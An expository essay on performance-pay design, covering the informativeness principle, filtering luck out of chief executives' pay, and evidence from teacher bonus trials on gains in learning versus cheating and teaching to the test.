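The *controllability principle*, a traditional rule of management accounting, holds that people should be held accountable only for what they can control. It appeals to a sense of fairness, but it can be hard to apply. Gay, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, found that superiors and subordinates disagree about how much the subordinate controlled. Read literally, the principle also bars a board from mentioning competitors' profits in its chief executive's contract, because the executive does not control them.

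The *informativeness principle* permits this. It comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and it asks whether a measure adds information about what the agent did, even if the agent cannot influence it. Let *a* be the agent's action, *x* the result and *y* some further measure. Let f(x, y; a) be the joint probability density of *x* and *y* when the agent takes action *a*. The further measure is worthless if this function splits into two factors:

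f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action appears only in *h*, and *h* does not contain *y*, so once *x* is known, *y* adds no information about the action. Holmstrom proves that if the function does not split this way, some contract based on both *x* and *y* leaves both sides better off than the best contract based on *x* alone.

Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or fall, whatever the executive does. In a rising market, the company's profit has a 90% chance of going up if the executive works hard and a 70% chance if not. In a falling market, the chances are 50% and 10%. The table shows the probability of each result if the executive works hard, divided by its probability if not.

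| | Market rises | Market falls | Board ignores the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit goes up | 1.3 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Profit goes down | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

A rise in profit is much stronger evidence of hard work in a falling market than in a rising one. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) shows that the best contract bases pay on the strength of such evidence, measured as the probability of the result if the executive works hard divided by its probability if the executive slacks. The contract pays a bonus when this ratio is above 1 and imposes a penalty when it is below 1, and both grow as the evidence gets stronger. The best contract therefore looks like a statistical inference, although the board in the model has nothing to infer because it already knows how the executive will respond to the contract.

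Holmstrom's own example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also stop because of a part he can't maintain. Which part failed is informative about his effort, so the best contract pays him more when the cause was the part he can't maintain. In accident insurance, by contrast, if a driver's care affects the chance of a crash but not the size of the damage, the size of the damage contains no further information about care. The best policy then charges the driver a fixed deductible, and a risk-neutral insurer pays the rest.

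Under the informativeness principle, any informative measure has some value, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. The principle does not give the size of that value, and *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that a designer needs to know it before paying for more precision. Holmstrom's proof also relies on the first-order approach, a simplification that checks only whether a small change in effort would benefit the agent. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) provides a condition that also covers large changes.

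Jobs with several stages can be an exception. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2017), in *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement*, consider a worker who prepares parts for later assembly. A separate measure of the preparation may be useless if the firm can measure the quality of the finished product reasonably well and that quality depends heavily on the preparation. This can hold even when the separate measure is free and contains information that no other measure does.

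### Subtracting the peers' results

*Relative performance evaluation* means judging an agent's results against those of others who face the same conditions. Holmström argues that a contract can use peers' profits to remove some of the outside luck in an executive's own profit, and so come closer to measuring what the executive did. This holds even though the method seems to break the controllability principle, because an executive does not control what other companies earn.

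The best adjustment follows from a short calculation. Let *v* be the variance of the luck in the company's share return, *w* the variance of an index of its peers' returns, and *c* the covariance of the two. If the board bases pay on the company's return minus β times the index, the variance of the remaining luck is

v − 2βc + β²w

The remaining variance is smallest when β = c/w, where it equals v − c²/w. The squared correlation ρ² between the company's luck and the index is c²/(vw), so this minimum equals v(1 − ρ²).

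With ρ = 0.8, the board removes 64% of the variance, leaving 36%, so the standard deviation falls to 60% of its old value. For example, if the company's return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the index has one of 20, then β is 0.8 × 30/20, or 1.2, and the typical swing due to luck falls from 30 points to 18. In a year when the company does 20 points better than expected and the index 15 points better, the adjusted result is 20 − 1.2 × 15, or 2 points.

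| Correlation with peers | Share of variance left | Share of standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |

Subtracting the index with β = 1 does nearly as well in the example, leaving a standard deviation of 18.4 points. But if the correlation were only 0.2, this subtraction would raise the standard deviation from 30 points to about 33, because it would add the peers' luck to the executive's own.

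Adjusting for peer performance can bring a large gain when luck is the only problem. In the two-action model with half control, no shortcut and *rv* = 1, a peer adjustment with ρ = 0.8 cuts *rv* to 0.36. This raises the best reward strength from 0.4 to 0.82 and the surplus from 0.10 to 0.20.

### What happened to pay when oil prices moved

If boards filtered out observable luck, a change in the oil price that nobody at the company caused would not change the chief executive's pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They first estimated how much a source of luck changed each company's performance. Then they measured how much pay changed with that part of performance alone, which should be zero if boards filter out luck completely.

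Their first sample was the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. Crude prices swung widely in those years for reasons American executives didn't control. At the end of 1985, for example, Saudi Arabia decided to increase production and the price collapsed.

They then studied 792 large American corporations from 1984 to 1991, using two other kinds of luck. One was the exchange rate, which affects how much foreign competition an industry faces. They weighted currencies by each country's share of the industry's imports, so toy makers and timber companies could have different luck in the same year. The other was the average performance of the other companies in the same industry.

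The table shows the percentage change in total pay when performance improved for any reason and when it improved through luck, with standard errors in brackets. Total pay includes salary, bonus and newly granted options.

| Source of luck | Improvement in performance | For any reason | Through luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 1 point of accounting return | 0.82 (0.16) | 2.15 (1.04) |
| Oil price | 1% of shareholder wealth | 0.38 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.17) |
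| Exchange rates | 1 point of accounting return | 2.36 (0.28) | 4.39 (2.17) |
| Exchange rates | 1% of shareholder wealth | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.23) |
| Industry average | 1 point of accounting return | 2.07 (0.21) | 4.00 (0.86) |
| Industry average | 1% of shareholder wealth | 0.25 (0.02) | 0.29 (0.19) |

Pay responded to luck about as strongly as to performance in general. Several of the luck estimates are larger, but most are too imprecise to show that boards paid extra for luck. The last estimate is also too imprecise to rule out no response to luck, but the other five do rule it out. Three very different kinds of luck lead to the same conclusion, which is reassuring.

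Stock options cannot explain the result, because Bertrand and Mullainathan left the gains on old options out of their figures and found the same pattern in salary and bonus alone, which a board can reset every year. Their figures probably understate the total reward for luck, because companies rarely adjusted options for market movements, so executives who held them gained automatically when the market rose. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, chief executives' bonuses are often not indexed to the performance of other companies in the industry.

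### Good luck and bad luck

Pay that rises and falls with luck exposes an executive to risk. If it rises with good luck but doesn't fall with bad luck, it is more like a gift, and the executive can also increase their expected pay by taking gambles that don't benefit shareholders. Suppose a decision is equally likely to raise or lower shareholder wealth by 10%. An executive whose pay rises 3.5% after a gain and stays the same after a loss gains 1.75% on average, while the shareholders' average gain is zero.

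The oil companies provide some evidence of this. Average pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in twelve of the seventeen years. In the other five, pay rose even though the price fell. This comparison is crude because executive pay was trending upwards throughout the period and could have risen in a bad year for that reason alone.

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran a similar test on the larger sample using industry-wide luck. When they measured performance by accounting returns, pay responded more to good luck than to bad, but it showed no such asymmetry in its response to performance in general. When they measured performance by shareholder wealth, they could not reject the hypothesis that pay responded equally to good and bad luck. The evidence that boards reward good luck more than they penalize bad luck is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reward luck at all.

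The Covid-19 pandemic was very bad luck for many companies. In *High Uncontrollability*, Caglio and Ditillo (2023) found that companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, tended to apply the controllability principle flexibly, adjusting goals, the monitoring of results and managers' pay. This may have been sensible, since targets set before the pandemic could have become meaningless. But relaxing targets in a collapse removes luck from pay only if the board also tightens them in a boom.

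### Why boards might pay for luck

One explanation, which Bertrand and Mullainathan call *skimming*, is that executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay. A chief executive who has filled the board with supporters can largely choose his own pay, and his main worry is that shareholders will notice. They look less closely in good years, so he takes more then, whether or not he had anything to do with the results.

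Companies with a watchful owner should then pay less for luck, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found that they did. Each additional board member who held at least 5% of the company's shares, not counting the chief executive, reduced the response of pay to luck by 33% when performance was measured by accounting returns. The reduction was 23% when it was measured by shareholder wealth, but this was not statistically significant. The response of pay to performance in general hardly changed, so these boards were not simply offering weaker incentives.

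Pay for luck also grew with tenure, but only when the board had no large shareholder. At those companies, an executive with nine years in the job received about 35% more for luck, on the accounting measure, than one who had just started. This fits the idea that executives gradually gain power over a board unless someone stops them.

Other signs of good oversight gave less consistent results. Smaller boards paid less for luck on the shareholder-wealth measure but not on the accounting one. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that a company that added a large shareholder to its board would not necessarily see the same drop in pay for luck, because companies with such shareholders may differ in other ways.

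Executives were still paid for luck when a large shareholder sat on the board, though less. An accounting gain of one percentage point from industry luck raised pay by about 3% with such a shareholder on the board and by about 4.5% without one. If one large shareholder were enough to prevent capture, capture would explain only a third of the reward for luck. More likely, one shareholder limits the executive's influence without ending it, and the remaining reward comes partly from capture and partly from something else.

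Retention could be part of that mixture. When oil prices rise, other companies may offer more for people who know how to run an oil company, and a board that excluded the boom's effect from pay would lose its chief executive. On this view, pay rises with luck because the market wage does, and the extra money has nothing to do with incentives.

The evidence that boards pay for luck to retain executives is weak. If rivals bid for executives in good times, executives should leave more often in good times, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant relationship between departures and industry returns, and the estimate was slightly negative. On the accounting measure, industries with the most turnover paid the least for luck. A board may still raise pay to stop an executive from leaving, and then no departure would appear in the data. The finding about large shareholders is harder to explain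 by retention, because they would need to keep a good executive as much as anyone.

It would also help to know whether the executives most in demand elsewhere have pay that is least filtered for luck. The retention explanation predicts this, but so does the capture explanation if famous chief executives have more influence over their boards.

A third possibility is that boards want executives to respond to the market. Holmström advises against fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay because doing so would distort investment. Suppose a company can drill wells that will earn an extra $50 million if the price rises. If the board excludes all profit from higher prices when it sets pay, it excludes the $50 million too, and the executive has no financial reason to drill.

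Bertrand and Mullainathan accept that boards should reward an executive who foresaw a price rise and prepared for it better than others did. But their method measures the average change in pay across the industry, so it captures what an executive received for responding just as every other oil executive did. This is a good answer to the claim that boards were rewarding foresight, but a less complete answer to Holmström. Ordinary investment also responds to prices, and a board might let pay depend partly on luck to protect that response.

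Boards may also find it hard to tell luck from skill or to estimate how much an outside event contributed. This difficulty cannot fully explain pay for luck, since anyone can look up the price of crude oil, and companies with large shareholders on the board filtered out more luck than others did. In an earlier working paper, *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (2000), Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that skimming fits poorly governed companies better, while the standard theory of incentives fits well-governed ones. That seems the fairest reading, though it is still unclear how much of the pay for luck serves shareholders.

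### Shortcuts that peer comparison opens

Relative performance evaluation removes shared luck, but it gives executives new ways to raise the measure, the easiest of which is to influence the choice of peers. If the board subtracts the peers' average return, replacing peers expected to return 8% a year with peers expected to return 5% raises the expected measure by three percentage points a year. An executive with enough power to resist filtering may also have enough to choose the peers.

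Executives can also gain by harming rivals. In an industry of two companies, a price war might cost one $10 million and the other $30 million. If the first company's executive earns a bonus on its profit minus the rival's, starting the war raises that measure by $20 million while the company's shareholders lose $10 million. Bertrand and Mullainathan give this as a reason why filtering on industry averages might be unwise, and it is one reason they also studied oil prices and exchange rates, which no executive can push down.

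A larger peer group weakens this incentive. If the rival were one of 20 equally weighted peers, its $30 million loss would lower the average by only $1.5 million, and the executive would no longer gain from the war. But a broad group may share less of the company's luck. If widening the group lowered the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, the adjustment would leave 75% of the variance instead of 36%.

Holmström adds that comparing people who work together discourages them from cooperating and may lead them to collude. If they all agree to work less, all their results fall and the relative measure does not change. The same concerns arise when schools pay teachers by rank.

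Executives can raise measured profit by cutting long-term spending, whether or not they are compared with a peer group. An executive who cancels $50 million of research raises this year's pre-tax profit by $50 million, and subtracting the peers' profits doesn't remove that gain. Filtering out luck can make the problem somewhat worse. In the two-action model with half control, an open shortcut (*s* = 1) and *rv* = 1, the best reward strength is 0.22. Cutting *rv* to 0.36 raises it to 0.31, and effort on the shortcut rises by the same amount. The surplus still grows, from 0.06 to 0.08, but a board that strengthens the bonus after removing luck should expect more gaming along with more honest work.

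Making executives wait longer to sell their shares and options is a more direct remedy, because the cost of the cancelled research then has time to affect the share price. Holmström thinks companies let executives sell options too quickly in the 1990s, and in 2016 he thought the waiting periods might still be too short.

Leaving luck in the measure can also encourage gaming. In an experiment by Helikum, Tan and Xu, managers were more likely to manipulate reported earnings when an external event had caused the company's poor results and the manipulation would also benefit other employees. People seem more willing to manipulate results when they do not feel responsible for the shortfall. Adjusting the target for the external event would remove the shortfall, along with that excuse for manipulation.

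Cohen, Fehrenbacher and colleagues (2024) found that control over a project affected managers' decisions to misreport by shifting costs, but only when the outcome under their contract was good. When the outcome was bad, managers shifted costs to about the same extent however much control they had.

### Learning from what one cannot control

The arguments for filtering assume that the agent already knows what matters for the job. In *The (Un)Controllability Principle*, Zureich (2023) argues that people focused on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it. A sales manager whose bonus does not depend on other regions may never study their results, even though those results would reveal a change in demand that is about to reach her own.

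Zureich tested this idea in a decision-making experiment. Participants made better decisions when their pay depended partly on factors outside their control, even though their economic incentives were weaker because their own choices had less effect on their pay. The improvement was greater when the outside factors were more informative and when participants were more focused on their goal. One would expect both patterns if people were learning from the factors that affected their pay.

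The result is evidence against omitting outside factors from a contract, but it does not clearly favour paying for luck over filtering it out, because an executive whose bonus depends on beating competitors also has a reason to study them. The effect may be smaller at the top of a company, since the head of an oil company presumably follows the oil price whatever the contract contains. It seems more relevant to managers lower down, who can do their daily work without looking beyond their own department.

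Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 business managers by Karl Schuhmacher and three colleagues. The researchers concluded that less controllable measures caused stress but also led managers to interpret their roles more flexibly and to work with peers on problems none of them could solve alone. The survey is weaker evidence of cause than Zureich's experiment, because companies may give broad measures to managers who already cooperate widely.

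## Teachers rewarded for test scores

Test scores depend partly on things a school doesn't control, such as which children enrol, what their homes are like and how they feel on the day of the test. No single figure can adjust for this luck in the way that the price of crude lets a board remove much of the luck from an oil executive's results. By 2002 nearly every American state still held its schools accountable for test scores. California alone spent nearly $700 million on rewards in 2001, with bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers at the schools that improved most. The states wanted students to gain lasting knowledge and skill, but their main measure was the score on a yearly test.

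### How much of a score is the school's doing

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) reports that differences between schools account for only 10 to 15% of the variance in pupils' scores. The rest is variation among pupils at the same school. Some of that comes from teachers, since gains also differ between classrooms within a school. The American Statistical Association said in a 2014 statement that teachers account for 1% to 14% of the variance in scores.

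Teachers can matter a lot even when the share is small, because it reflects only how much they differ in quality. If all teachers were equally good, the share would be zero, even if pupils learned everything they knew at school. A share of 1% means that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and a share of 14% means 0.37. But a reward based on scores has to separate this contribution from everything else that affects scores.

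Chance makes this harder because schools are small. The median American elementary school has 69 pupils in each grade. If schools account for 12% of the variance in pupils' scores, the standard deviation of true school averages is 0.35 times that of pupils' scores. On the same scale, chance differences in which 69 children enroll add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A 95% confidence interval for an average school then runs from roughly the 26th to the 74th percentile of schools, close to Kane and Staiger's figure of the 25th to the 75th. One-off events, such as a disruptive pupil or a dog barking outside during the test, add further error.

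Each year North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet to the 25 schools with the largest average test-score gains. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of its elementary schools made this list at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Small schools made the list more often because their results varied more, not because they taught better on average. For the same reason, they were over-represented at the bottom, where the state sent assistance teams. All but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%. Staff at a large school had little reason to work for the banner, because they were very unlikely to win it whatever they did.

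States also rewarded improvement, which is even harder to measure. If a school's scores changed only because of luck, a rise one year would tend to be followed by a fall the next, and successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade maths in North Carolina, which implies that about 74% of the variance in yearly changes came from temporary fluctuations.

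They then estimated how much of the variance between schools came from temporary factors under three ways of scoring them.

| Measure | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain of the same pupils since last year | 56% | 34% |
| Change from last year's pupils to this year's | over 80% | over 60% |

A school's average score is the steadiest measure, but much of that steadiness may come from the families the school serves, which also change little from year to year. Tracking the same pupils over time removes part of the families' influence. The remaining differences between schools are smaller, so luck accounts for a larger share of them.

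Some proposed rules would have penalised schools for bad luck. Early drafts of the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law on school accountability, would have required every school to improve in reading and maths each year. North Carolina's share of pupils proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999, yet fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both subjects five years in a row. Congress rewrote the provision after an analysis showed the problem.

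For a school to win an award, California required each sizeable ethnic or low-income group in it to meet its own target. If each group had an 80% chance of doing so and the groups' results were independent, a school with one group would pass 80% of the time and a school with four groups 41% of the time. Among the smallest fifth of California's elementary schools, diverse schools were only about half as likely as homogeneous ones to win an award, although their scores had grown slightly more. The rule was meant to protect minority pupils, but it tended to direct award money away from their schools, and a district could have raised its chances of winning by segregating its pupils.

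Averaging several years of results reduces the noise. Kane and Staiger found that the best weighted average of past scores more than doubled the predictable share of variation in future performance, and that a simple average usually achieved over half of this improvement.

### Value-added scores

A pupil's value-added score is their measured gain minus the gain predicted from earlier scores, and sometimes from family background. Suppose pupils who scored 40 last year typically gain 8 points, and those who scored 70 typically gain 5. If a teacher has one pupil of each kind, and they gain 12 and 4 points, their value-added scores are +4 and −1, and the teacher's average is 1.5. The prediction acts as a baseline, so the teacher doesn't lose by taking on a weak pupil.

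However, the predicted scores used as a baseline have to be accurate. In North Carolina, children of better-educated parents started with higher scores and also gained more each year, so if the predictions ignored parents, these children's teachers would get credit for some of the parents' work. Critics worry most about differences between children that aren't recorded in any database. For example, a head teacher might regularly assign the most motivated children to a favourite colleague.

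The economist Jesse Rothstein tested value-added models for bias in 2010 by checking whether fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect their pupils' gains in fourth grade. Teachers can't influence gains made the year before, so the large apparent effects suggested that schools were sorting pupils in ways the models missed. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff responded in 2014 by examining what happened when a teacher with a high value-added score moved to another school or grade. Test scores there rose by about as much as the teacher's earlier record predicted, which implies little bias on average.

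Rothstein then repeated that test in North Carolina and found that when better-rated teachers arrived, the incoming pupils' scores from the previous year tended to be higher too. He took this as a sign that the pupils had changed along with the teacher. Chetty and his colleagues answered that the pattern came largely from using overlapping data to rate the teachers and to score the pupils. Both sides accept that the scores contain some information about teaching, but they disagree about how much bias remains. Chetty's data came mostly from years in which little depended on a teacher's value-added score, so they cannot show how well the score would work once it determined pay.

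### Answer sheets, pass marks and practice exams

The most obvious shortcut for a teacher is to change pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of this in the test results of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, when the pupils had moved to other teachers. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a block of consecutive questions, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

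In honest classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated, so the number of classrooms that showed both, beyond what chance would produce, gives an estimate of cheating. The estimate was 4–5% of classrooms a year. This is probably too low, because when Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets themselves, changing six answers for half a class, their method caught fewer than 60% of the cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classrooms in which a good teacher produced the same gains.

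In spring 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
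| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| City average | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

The suspected classrooms lost much of their gains on the retest, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answer patterns kept nearly all of theirs. This is unusually strong evidence of gaming, because Jacob and Levitt picked out the classrooms before anyone knew the retest results.

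Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils who failed to reach a minimum score. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of cheating on any one test by about 0.43 percentage points and the rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Cheating did not increase significantly in stronger classrooms. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

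Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less common in mixed-grade classes, where the teacher would have had to handle two sets of correct answers. Some conditions that make cheating harder are inexpensive for a school district to impose.

Teachers who don't cheat can still choose which pupils to help. When a school's rating depends on the share of pupils who pass, extra help raises the rating only if it moves a pupil across the pass mark. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the test after the federal law came into force with earlier pupils who had had similar scores in third grade. Under the new rules, average scores rose and pupils in the middle of the range did better, but the weakest pupils did not, and the evidence on the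 strongest was mixed. The city's own reforms of 1996 had produced a similar pattern. Chicago teachers who cheated appear to have made the same choice, since they most often altered answers for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles, just below the norm that counted for probation.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a trial in western Kenya that examined a more ordinary shortcut, practice for the exam. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21–43% of a month's salary and went to teachers at the schools with the best average scores or the greatest improvement on the district exams. The charity counted only pupils who had enrolled before the programme began, so that schools could not recruit strong pupils for the exam. It also gave a very low score to any pupil who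 missed the exam, so that schools could not benefit from keeping weak pupils away.

Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but two thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exam. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice paper received 15 points, and one who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so sitting the exam raised the score even if the pupil had learned nothing. The dropout rate, which the penalty was supposed to reduce, did not change.

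Pupils in the prize schools scored higher on the exams used to award the prizes. On separate exams that the charity wrote and did not link to prizes, the estimated gains were small and statistically insignificant. Gains were also larger on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that pupils had learned how to take multiple-choice tests. Teachers were still absent about 20% of the time and set no more homework, but their schools held more exam-preparation sessions. The gains on the prize-linked exams did not last after the prizes ended.

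Glewwe and colleagues cannot rule out a small gain in real learning, since their estimates on the unrewarded exams were mostly positive. Their trial shows most clearly how a programme can look much better on the measure it rewards than on any other.

### A different result in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial with a better result. The researchers randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, to three equal groups. Teachers in the first group received bonuses based on the whole school's results, those in the second received bonuses based on their own students' results, and those in the third received none. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

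After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. The average gain of 0.22 would move a median pupil up nine percentile points. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which carried no reward, and both weak and strong pupils gained. The bonuses cost about 25% less than an alternative programme of extra teachers and materials, which raised scores by less than half as much.

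The multitask model suggests that a bonus could have drawn teachers away from science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two conditions under which it would do little harm, or even good. Teachers may start out making so little effort that the bonus adds more work than it diverts, and practice for the exam may teach students nearly as much as ordinary lessons do.

In an invented example, an hour of good teaching produces one unit of learning. A bonus makes the teacher work longer but spend the whole time on exam practice.

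| Hours before the bonus | Hours with the bonus | Learning before | Learning after, if an hour of practice teaches 0.8 | Learning after, if it teaches 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Learning rises only if the teacher was doing little before and practice is a good substitute for teaching. Both may have been true in India, where an earlier national survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonus worked mainly because the teachers who came to school taught more, and more effectively, not because more of them came.

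But Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often, so low starting effort cannot by itself explain why the two trials had different results. The difference in exams is a more likely explanation. Kenyan teachers already held evening and holiday sessions to prepare students for a familiar multiple-choice exam, and could hold more of them. In India, according to the working-paper version of *Teacher Performance Pay*, the bonuses depended on independently administered tests that included both textbook exercises and questions meant to test understanding. Scores rose on both.

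The pay rules differed too. The Indian bonus depended on pupils' average improvement, so a teacher could earn more by helping almost any child. In Kenya, schools competed for a limited number of prizes, and about half won nothing. A typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, six of them in the eligible grades, while a typical Indian school had three, so a Kenyan teacher's own efforts had less effect on the reward. Group size seems to matter. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years and school-wide bonuses by 0.15, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The Kenyan programme was also originally meant to last only one year, which gave teachers little reason to work on improvements that would take longer.

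The two trials also differed in how they checked for distortion. The Kenyan trial compared scores on different exams, while the Indian result that attracted most attention compared scores in different subjects. One Indian teacher usually taught every subject to a class, and a child who reads better will probably do better on a science test. Rising science scores are good evidence that teachers did not neglect science, but weaker evidence that they avoided exam practice. No trial changed the exam, the pay rule and teachers' starting effort one at a time, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

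Two experiments with teacher bonuses in the United States, one in New York and one in Tennessee, found no effect on learning. One would expect teachers' effort before the bonuses to be higher there.

### Pay for percentile

Most pupils are too far from a pass mark for a teacher's help to change whether they pass. Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a rule that gives every pupil a mark within reach. The authority matches each pupil with others, preferably at different schools, who started the year with the same score. They all take the same test at the end of the year. A pupil's percentile is the share of these matched pupils who score lower, and the teacher's bonus depends on the class's average percentile.

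Suppose a teacher has three pupils, each matched with four others. For each pupil, the teacher earns a bonus of $400 multiplied by the pupil's percentile. The teacher has time to give one pupil extra help, which would add five points to that pupil's final score.

| Pupil's starting score | Final score without help | Matched pupils' final scores | Percentile without help | Percentile with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
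| 30 | 38 | 31, 35, 41, 47 | 50% | 75% |
| 55 | 58 | 52, 56, 61, 66 | 50% | 75% |
| 85 | 88 | 84, 86, 91, 95 | 50% | 75% |

Helping any of the three pupils adds $100 to the teacher's pay. If the teacher instead earned $400 for each pupil who scored at least 60, helping the middle pupil would add $400, and helping either of the others would add nothing.

Suppose a teacher earns a prize *B* each time a pupil beats an equally good rival on a test. Let *h* be the rise in the pupil's chance of winning when better teaching adds one point to the pupil's expected score. One more point is then worth *Bh* to the teacher, so if it is worth *V* to society, the authority should set B = V/h. For example, if a point is worth $5 and raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, the prize should be $250. A noisier test lowers *h*, so the prize has to be larger. With the prize set this way, the teacher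 puts the right amount of effort into every pupil, because each one is in an even contest. As with executives paid relative to their peers, luck that affects all the matched pupils cancels out.

This result depends on matched pupils having similar prospects. The dispute over value-added scores therefore applies here too, since two children with the same starting score may have very different homes. The rule also rewards whatever improves a pupil's rank. If exam practice does so with less effort than teaching, teachers will still hold practice sessions, though now for every pupil.

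Paying teachers for percentiles had its best result in a trial in 216 schools in western China. *Pay by Design* compared it with bonuses for a class's average score and for its average gain. Teachers paid for percentiles outperformed both other groups, and pupils of all abilities gained. An earlier report of the trial, also titled *Pay by Design*, found that how intensively teachers taught also changed, so the higher scores were probably not just a measurement artifact.

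Results in Africa were less favourable to pay for percentile. A trial in 180 Tanzanian public primary schools compared it with a simpler rule that paid teachers for each pupil who passed any of several thresholds, from basic skills upwards. Both raised scores, but the threshold rule raised them at least as much and was easier to run. Most pupils are near one of the thresholds, so the rule avoids much of the pass-mark problem. It also gives teachers a definite goal, such as getting a child to read a sentence. A pupil's percentile, by contrast, depends on children the teacher will never meet, and the theory behind pay for percentile assumes that teachers can work out how to respond.

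Neal and several colleagues offered pay-for-percentile bonuses to sixth-grade teachers in rural Uganda. Schools there sometimes encourage weak pupils to leave before the final primary exam, because poor results attract the attention of officials. The bonuses did not raise maths scores overall, but fewer pupils dropped out. Attendance and maths scores improved in schools that had textbooks, while the bonuses had no effect in schools without them. Teachers without books may have so little control over what pupils learn that no pay rule would make much difference.

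### Changing the questions

A pay rule based on ranks also avoids the need to put tests from different years on the same scale. To make scores comparable, a testing authority tends to keep the format and reuse some of the questions, which makes coaching easier. Mistakes in matching the scales can also be serious. One such mistake led New York City to wrongly send 9,000 pupils to summer school in 1999. Barlevy and Neal therefore suggest pairing ranks with a completely new test each time. The authority can track progress over the years with a separate test that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

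Familiarity with a test's format can greatly affect scores. Kane and Staiger cite New Jersey results in which 86% of pupils could add decimals laid out vertically, but only 46% could do so when the same kind of sum was laid out horizontally. For subtraction the figures were 78% and 30%. A teacher who knew the layout in advance could raise scores sharply by drilling it, without improving pupils' understanding of decimals. Kentucky's results suggest coaching on a large scale. Between 1992 and 1996, gains on the state's own fourth-grade maths test were four times as large as those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no rewards attached. The tests covered somewhat different skills, which may explain part of the gap. But when researchers asked Kentucky teachers why scores had risen, more than half named familiarity with the test as important, and only 16% named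 broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

Keeping a test's content secret has its own drawback, which the economist Edward Lazear described in 2006 by comparing tests with speed traps. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. Otherwise, they may slow down everywhere or decide that the risk of a fine is too small to worry about.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers two of them, and the teacher earns $100 for each tested topic that the class has learned. A teacher who knows which two will be tested teaches only those. If the topics are secret, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so the teacher expects to earn $20 for teaching it. A teacher who values the effort of teaching a topic at $15 will then teach all ten. One who values it at $30 will teach none, but would have taught the two tested topics if they had been announced. Secrecy therefore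 requires a strong reward or willing teachers, and when incentives are weak it is better to announce a few essential topics.

Secrecy also makes pay less certain. A teacher who covers five of the ten topics has a 22% chance of having covered neither tested topic, and the same chance of having covered both. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this trade-off in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). A cautious agent who doesn't know which task will count spreads effort across all of them as insurance, which is what the designer wants. But some risk remains, and the agent has less reason to work hard overall. In their model, secrecy is most useful when the designer needs every task done and the agent knows better than the designer which are easy to exploit.

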